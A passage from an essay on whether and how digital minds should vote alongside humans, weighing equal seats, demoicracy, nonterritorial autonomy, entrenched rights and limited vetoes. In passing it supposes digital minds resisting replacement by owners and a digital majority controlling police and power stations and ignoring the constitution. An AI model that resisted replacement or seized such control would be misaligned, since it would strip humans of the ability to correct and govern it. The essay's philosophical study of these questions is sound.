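How much a copy's vote should count also depends on the purpose of voting. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says that voting might be a way to collect many different perspectives to find the truth, or a way to add up what people want.

If the purpose of voting is to find the truth, identical copies contribute very little. When n voters make equally reliable estimates and the correlation between any two is r, their average is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. A million copies are therefore as informative as about two independent voters if the correlation is 0.5, and about a hundred if it is 0.01. But loyal members of a human political party have correlated opinions too, and nobody proposes to give them a fraction of a vote. A polity that gave correlated votes less weight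 only when digital minds cast them would have to explain why.

If voting adds up what people want, copies should count in full. A million copies facing deletion have a million lives to lose, even if they all give the same reason for wanting to live. Sebo says that a bloc of minds reasoning identically might be worrying, as any tyranny of the majority is, but that on our current understanding of democracy, perhaps their numbers should still decide the outcome.

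Sebo also asks whether votes should reflect how likely a being is to matter morally, or how much it matters. Such weights could favor humans without mentioning them, since people are more certain that humans are conscious. But Sebo worries that humans and AI systems would each rank their own kind higher. Equal seats avoid the need to agree on a ranking, but they still require an electoral roll. Sebo distinguishes participants, who help make decisions, from stakeholders, whose interests others have to consider. A digital mind that could suffer but couldn't understand an election would be a stakeholder, much as an infant is.

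### The case for a digital vote

Bradley and Saad argue that it could be wrong to leave digital minds out of politics. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains to be safe and useful. Emma must live under laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or freely sign a contract. The company also doesn't let her express political views, because it wants a product that won't offend customers. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them.

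Two common principles in democratic theory support this. One gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the other to everyone who has to obey it. Emma qualifies under both, and her dependence on hardware is irrelevant under either unless a theorist adds that only human interests or human obedience count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and think that even artificial persons who felt nothing would be entitled to full political enfranchisement. But they reject the idea that artificial persons should simply live under principles designed for humans, so their view leaves room for a different voting system.

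Emma has no vote. Equal seats would give her one with at least half the average weight, and a share in the digital unit's veto. That is much better than exclusion, and more than digital minds might otherwise get. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights.

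Emma could still reasonably object that a human's vote counted a thousand times as much as hers. The average is a poor comparison for her because nearly everyone included in it is digital too. Like Ana's upload, she would compare herself with a human whose mind worked like her own. The human need for food would justify the difference on only a few questions. Bradley and Saad are skeptical of defending such treatment as the lesser evil, because people have justified many atrocities by claiming they had to harm outsiders for their own group's good.

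Designers might try to avoid the complaint by making minds that are happy with a vote that counts for less. Shulman and Bostrom think the digital minds' own support would strengthen the case for protecting humans, but they ask whether there is something wrong with engineering that support. Parents routinely teach their children values, but many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular ones. Bradley and Saad add that Emma can't have consented to the process that would make her agree, because it starts before she can consent to anything.

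### One unit for very different minds

The digital unit might also represent digital minds poorly. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. An upload who remembers a childhood and misses its mother could have much more in common with a human than with most other members of its own unit. Shulman and Bostrom also describe possible minds as simple as an insect's and others with more computing power than all of today's humans combined. Some might want things that are very easy to provide, such as for a particular red button to be pressed at least once, and would have no stake in a tax law after that.

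All digital minds would need hardware and electricity, so they would share an interest against humans who want the same land and energy. But they would also compete with each other for hardware and electricity. Owners might want to replace old minds with new ones, and the old minds would have good reason to resist. By Primus's test, digital minds would be an interest group on only a few questions.

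A small group inside the digital unit could end up worse off than humans would be without any special protection. Suppose each unit has 50 seats, and there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, including 8 billion uploads. There would be 160 million humans per human seat and 160 billion digital minds per digital seat. Even with proportional representation inside the digital unit, the uploads would have enough votes for only a twentieth of a seat, while the humans would have 50 seats. If equal seats are justified because a small group with distinctive needs shouldn't depend on a huge majority, the uploads could make the same argument.

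One answer would be to divide the digital minds into several kinds, each with its own equal share. With nine digital kinds, humans would have a tenth of the seats, and the digital kinds together could always outvote them. This would also give people a reason to design new kinds of mind, because each recognized kind would bring more seats. A company could gain a great deal by making a few thousand minds of a new kind, even if it would gain nothing by making another trillion copies of an existing one.

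## Reasons for equal weight that do not depend on place

Equal seats might help distinct peoples govern themselves, reassure a partner that expects to become weak, slow down bad laws or protect a group's vital interests. None of these benefits obviously depends on territory, so each could be a reason to give humans and digital minds the same number of seats.

### Peoples who govern together

The European Union has about 450 million citizens, but in figures from 2008, fewer than 15 percent thought of themselves mainly as Europeans. Political theorists call a union like this a demoicracy, from *demoi*, the plural of the Greek word for a people. Nicolaïdis (2013), in *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, presents it as a third way between separate nation-states and a single European state. The peoples open up to one another and recognize one another's histories, welfare arrangements and political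 systems, but don't merge.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, adapt Rawls's veil of ignorance to work out the rules of such a union. They place representatives of citizens and representatives of whole peoples behind the veil, and conclude that citizens and peoples should have equal rights in making laws. The EU comes close to this, with a Parliament for citizens and a Council for the governments of the member states.

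These two kinds of equality conflict when the peoples differ in size. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta. If each country has one vote, a Maltese citizen has as much weight as about 150 Germans, but Malta has almost no influence if every citizen counts the same. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig think a union has to balance the two because it can't fully achieve both. For most laws, the Council needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, with Malta and Germany counting equally, and those states must represent 65 percent of the EU's population.

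Demoicracy therefore offers less support for equal seats than it seems to. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig also say that they presuppose the equality of peoples as a condition of fair bargaining and do not try to justify it. They therefore offer no argument to someone who doubts that a small people should count as much as a large one.

A kind of mind is also probably not a people. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig define a people as a political community that shares a purpose and has the institutions to govern itself. Estonians fit this definition, but humans as a whole do not, since they have almost 200 governments and no common parliament or parties. Humans and digital minds could each build such institutions, but Ana and her upload might still follow the same news and support the same party, which would make them members of one people more than of two. Even a distinct people doesn't automatically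 get a place in the EU's institutions. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig point out that Estonians have a place because they have a state, while the far more numerous Catalans have neither.

The theory also brings back the freedom to move, because one of Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's seven principles is that the right to leave a country should come with a right to enter the others and gradually become a full member there. Neither a human nor a digital-born mind could use such a right to join the other kind, although a weaker version might let a human who settled in a digitally governed town vote there. Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2015), in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union*, hold that every people also keeps a veto over the basic rules and a right to leave the union. Britain used that right in 2020, but two kinds of mind that live intermingled would struggle to use it.

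Cheneval and colleagues describe two ways a demoicracy could lose its purpose. The peoples might merge into one, or the union might take over so many powers that the peoples could no longer govern themselves. Nicolaïdis suspects the European version may be only a temporary balance. For humans and digital minds, the second danger could exist from the start, because it isn't clear how much they could govern separately.

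### What each kind could govern on its own

Karl Renner, an Austrian Social Democrat, faced a similar problem in the last decades of the Habsburg Empire. Germans, Czechs and others lived in the same towns, so no border could give each nation its own territory. Between 1897 and 1918, Renner developed a plan to organize each nation as a public corporation with authority over its members wherever they lived. Arzoz (2020), in *Karl Renner's Theory of National Autonomy*, explains that the corporations would run schools, universities, theaters and museums, and that members would have to help pay for them. The state would keep control of the economy and welfare because, Renner reasoned, nations pursue their goals over centuries and can wait, while workers need bread every day.

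Renner's party colleague Otto Bauer had a similar plan. His national associations would have had their own parliaments, governments and budgets, according to *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)*. Nobody carried out either plan in full, but *Nonterritorial autonomy and minority disempowerment* reports that Hungary, Serbia and Estonia have passed laws for self-government without territory.

This type of arrangement could suit humans and digital minds for some purposes. Humans could set their own rules for hospitals, food safety and raising children. Digital minds could set rules for how their members back up, merge or alter themselves. Neither group would need extra votes in a common legislature to make these rules.

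But the two groups would probably argue most about land, energy and hardware, which belong to the part of government that Renner left to the state. He hoped to calm national conflict by separating schools and language from economic matters, but the conflict between humans and digital minds would be largely about economic matters. Humans who controlled their hospitals but had no say over electricity might be unable to keep those hospitals running. Even a decision about making copies, which looks like an internal matter for digital minds, would affect how much electricity was left for everyone else.

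Renner didn't propose equal seats in the common government either. Arzoz explains that nations were to share central power in proportion to their numbers. Bauböck (2004), in *Political autonomy or cultural minority rights?*, says Renner and Bauer wanted separate voter rolls only for the national councils. When the province of Moravia introduced separate German and Czech rolls in 1905, Bauer strongly condemned them. So the best-known theory of self-government for intermingled peoples counts against dividing a common legislature by kind.

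Bauböck criticizes Renner's plan for requiring everyone to belong to exactly one nation, even though people may choose and change it. According to NTAutonomy, a research project at the University of Vienna, one basic question for any such system is what to do with people who feel no nationality. A human with a partly artificial brain would raise the same question.

Bauböck also worries about segregation. In South Tyrol, in northern Italy, the authorities divide public services and government jobs between language groups according to a census, and he finds that this has deepened the division between the groups. Humans and digital minds with separate schools, courts and news could likewise become more distinct as peoples because the law had treated them as such. That might strengthen a later claim to equal seats, but it would be a poor reason to separate them.

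### A guarantee for the side that expects to weaken

The small states got equal seats in 1787 because they could refuse to join the Union otherwise. Humans might have similar leverage if they still controlled the government when digital minds first asked for votes. Once humans had shared power, a growing digital majority could outvote them, so they would want a guarantee beforehand.

Such a guarantee could benefit digital minds as well. Suppose that if humans keep all political power, they get 60 units of whatever they value and digital minds get 10. If the two share power and the digital majority treats humans well, humans get 70 and digital minds 80. If the majority treats them badly, humans get 20 and digital minds 90. Humans who cared only about their own result would share power only if they thought the chance of good treatment was above 80 percent. At 60 percent they would refuse, although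 both groups would gain if the digital minds could reliably promise to treat humans well.

The example shows why humans might want a guarantee but not why it should be half the seats. It also depends on humans being entitled to refuse. If a digital mind like Emma already has a right to vote, humans can't fairly demand half the legislature in exchange for no longer withholding it. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar concern about theories that set shares by bargaining power, which they think come close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their strength.

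The U.S. Constitution contains a clear example of an unjust bargain. Article V protects equal representation in the Senate from amendment, and *The Senate* notes that it also protected two other clauses until 1808. One of them stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Some southern delegates had insisted on this as a condition of joining the Union, and the people it would harm had no part in the negotiations.

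Minds created after a bargain between humans and digital minds would also have had no part in making it. If the digital population doubled every year and nobody deleted any minds, after ten years fewer than one digital mind in a thousand would have existed when the two sides made the bargain. Humans, too, are born into constitutions, debts and treaties. No living American agreed to the Constitution, and Wyoming became a state only in 1890. Public life would be impossible if each generation could ignore all such commitments. Cheneval and colleagues go further and say that no theory explains how a people could be founded democratically.

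However, inheriting a rule doesn't make it fair. In *The Senate*, Baker and Dinkin write that "historical explanation is not contemporary justification", and the same applies to a bargain with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a compromise that looks attractive beforehand would still be permissible when someone had to carry it out. Their test is again what humans would accept for themselves, and few people would accept a thousandth of their neighbor's voting weight because their grandparents had agreed to it. The agreement could add to the reasons later minds would already have to respect human property or safety, but by itself it could hardly justify a permanent difference in voting weight.

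Designers could also make minds that want to keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and engineering a child's preferences. A programmer may have to choose some set of preferences, since there is no natural default, and might be able to include respect for humans without causing inner conflict. But Bostrom and Shulman also say that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect AI systems. Support from later minds designed this way would make the bargain more stable, but it would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

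Humans might not need seats to make the bargain reliable. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together and make sure both understand how it works. Or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it, which would make it harder for the more capable side to hide a flaw. The second approach would fail if humans couldn't design a good enough system. But seats would also fail if a digital majority controlled the police and the power stations and decided to ignore the constitution. Any guarantee needs enough digital minds who are willing, or have reason, to uphold it.

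### A second majority, but whose?

A legislature with two chambers passes a law only when a majority in each chamber supports it. Suppose each chamber passes 30 percent of bad bills and 80 percent of good ones, and judges each bill independently of the other chamber. Together they pass 9 percent of bad bills and 64 percent of good ones. If the chambers always made the same mistakes, a second one would change nothing. A useful second chamber therefore needs members who are likely to make different mistakes, but the groups that elect them don't need equal weight.

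One argument for choosing those members by kind is that copies can share faults. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind, find a psychological weakness and use it against every copy. A million copies might then vote for a harmful law for the same bad reason. Humans wouldn't share that weakness, so requiring their agreement might stop the law. Digital minds could likewise notice errors that humans tend to make.

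However, humans might not be a very independent check, because Bostrom and Shulman also expect that powerful AI systems might easily persuade people. Variety among the digital members of a second chamber could also provide a check, because members from many unrelated designs would be less likely to share one design's fault. Choosing members by lot or giving them longer terms could add variety too, without giving any kind of mind extra seats.

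As another alternative, Baker and Dinkin propose basing Senate seats on population and requiring more than a simple majority to pass laws. They argue that this would keep the advantages of the present Senate without its disadvantages. If humans were 1 percent of the population, this rule would do little to protect them, but it would still slow hasty laws. Anyone who objects that it leaves humans unprotected is no longer defending equal seats as a way to improve lawmaking in general.

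Delay has drawbacks. If digital minds think a thousand times as fast as humans, a month for human members to study a bill would feel like 83 years to the digital minds. Requiring a second majority also makes bad laws harder to repeal.

Extra seats can bring other rewards. Baker and Dinkin argue that the Senate unjustifiably moves wealth from large states to small ones. Humans with half the seats could similarly demand payment for supporting laws that did not affect them. If the chamber existed mainly to catch errors, there would be no reason to give them that opportunity.

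### How much humans need

Protecting humans' food, air and safety doesn't require giving them most of the world's resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Either group could get everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent.

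Someone who only wanted to maximize total well-being would consider the third option about 99.99 percent as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective it could also be more than 90 percent as good as giving everything to humans. They expect digital minds to increase total wealth by many orders of magnitude, so even a tiny share could make humans extremely rich. Each side would therefore give up little to avoid the outcome it feared most.

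The compromise depends heavily on this growth. The table assumes that humans now control everything and shows what they would have if the total grew.

| Total resources, compared with today | Humans have 0.01 percent | Humans have 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.0001 times today's total | 0.1 times |
| 10 times as large | 0.001 times | The same as today |
| 10,000 times as large | The same as today | 1,000 times |
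| 1,000,000 times as large | 100 times | 100,000 times |

If humans received 0.01 percent of the total, they would be poorer than they are now until the total had grown 10,000-fold, and they could starve long before that. A safer rule would give them a fixed amount or the percentage, whichever was larger.

The 10 percent share comes from Bostrom and Shulman's later work. They suggest that the humans around at the time should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example a tenth, distributed broadly among them. They also suggest that each person should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which comes to 0.0008 percent in total for 8 billion people. They think the case for the tenth is weaker than the case for the smaller guarantee.

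A share of resources protects humans by giving them control over their own part. Half the seats would also give them a say in how digital minds used the other 90 or 99.99 percent. If new wealth were available only when both groups agreed on how to divide it, and each group valued every extra unit as much as the last, a standard bargaining model would predict an even split. Humans could then get half of all new wealth, which is five times the larger share that Bostrom and Shulman suggest and 5,000 times the smaller one.

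If humans had wealth but no political power, a digital majority could tax their property away, or let them keep their farmland while diverting the rivers that water it. Humans would need some protection against this, but it could be limited to the property and living conditions that the share was supposed to secure.

Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human population with other minorities that society preserves despite the expense, including the elderly, people with disabilities, white rhinos and the British royal family. None of these has half the seats in a legislature. The comparison is a little worrying, since a rhino depends entirely on its protectors' goodwill. Humans have a strong claim to more security than a rhino has, and digital minds would too if their survival depended on hardware that others wanted to replace. But their interest in security justifies half the seats only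 if no narrower measure would protect it.

### Narrower guarantees

| Device | Reasons for equal seats that it serves | Cost of equal seats that it avoids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrenched rights** | Vital interests, assurance | Unequal votes on every question | Depends on judges and on governments that obey them |
| **Veto on listed subjects** | Vital interests, assurance, self-government, and a second majority on those subjects | Power to block unrelated laws | Almost any law can affect energy or land |
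| **Guarantee with a review or end date** | Assurance during a transition | Binding later minds indefinitely | May end when humans are weakest |

A constitution could entrench certain rights, so that a simple majority of the whole population couldn't repeal them. It could guarantee everyone enough food or electricity to live, protect a human share of resources, and forbid forced uploading or deletion. Every vote for the legislature could then have the same weight, because making more copies wouldn't weaken these rights.

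As Bauböck explains, the Belgian constitution makes the Brussels region officially bilingual, which reassures the shrinking Flemish community that French speakers moving there won't endanger its rights. Flemish residents can keep using Dutch in public offices whatever their share of the population. But this guarantee still depends partly on territory, while rights for humans and digital minds would have to follow individuals wherever they lived or ran.

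Rights can also require a government to act. If data centers were already taking over farmland, a court could order the government to stop them, whereas humans with half the seats could only block new laws. Judges would then have great power, and each side would want to influence their selection. One of Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principles is that the highest court should represent peoples and citizens equally. A court with some judges chosen by humans and some by digital minds might win more trust from both, though someone would again have to decide who belonged to which group. Winning in court also doesn't guarantee a remedy, as Bosnia and Herzegovina's failure to carry out the *Sejdić and Finci* judgment shows.

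A limited veto would give humans and digital minds a direct say where judges might fail to protect them. The EU works partly this way. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig note that its governments decide most laws by majority vote, but must all agree on rules about the languages its institutions use. Humans could have a veto over laws that threatened the food supply, and digital minds could have one over laws on deletion or forced changes to a mind. Laws about prison sentences or income tax would need only an ordinary majority, with every vote counting the same.

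The double majority that the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Lockport* offers some support for this approach. Deciding what belonged on the list would be the hard part. A law on prison sentences might lead to more prisons, which would use farmland. If humans could veto it for that reason, the limited veto would soon become a general one. An independent panel could require the objecting group to show a serious and direct threat within a short period. The legislature would also need a quorum rule that stopped either group from blocking everything by staying away, as Bosnia and Herzegovina's Serb delegates have done.

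A scheduled review or end date would give minds created after the original agreement a chance to reject terms that others had accepted for them. The protection for the slave trade had an end date, unlike equal seats in the Senate or Lebanon's supposedly temporary parity. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, particularly changes that could remove people's will to reverse them.

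Humans could reasonably fear such a date. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as in the past, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. If there is normally one such upheaval a century and digital society moves a thousand times as fast, there would be ten a year, or 800 in an 80-year life. A guarantee that lasted only until the next crisis would therefore give humans almost no protection.

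The rule for renewal matters as much as the date. If the guarantee ended unless both groups renewed it, the digital majority could end it by doing nothing, but if it continued until both agreed to end it, humans could keep it forever. A panel chosen by lot from both groups might decide instead. It would have to check whether humans were still at risk and how later minds viewed the arrangement, and it could extend the guarantee for a limited time without giving either group complete control.

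Equal seats are also hard to phase out gradually, because a bloc that drops from 50 seats out of 100 to 49 can no longer block anything the other bloc wants. A list of protected subjects can shrink one item at a time. For example, humans who had secured their own electricity supply could give up their veto over the power grid and keep the one over food.
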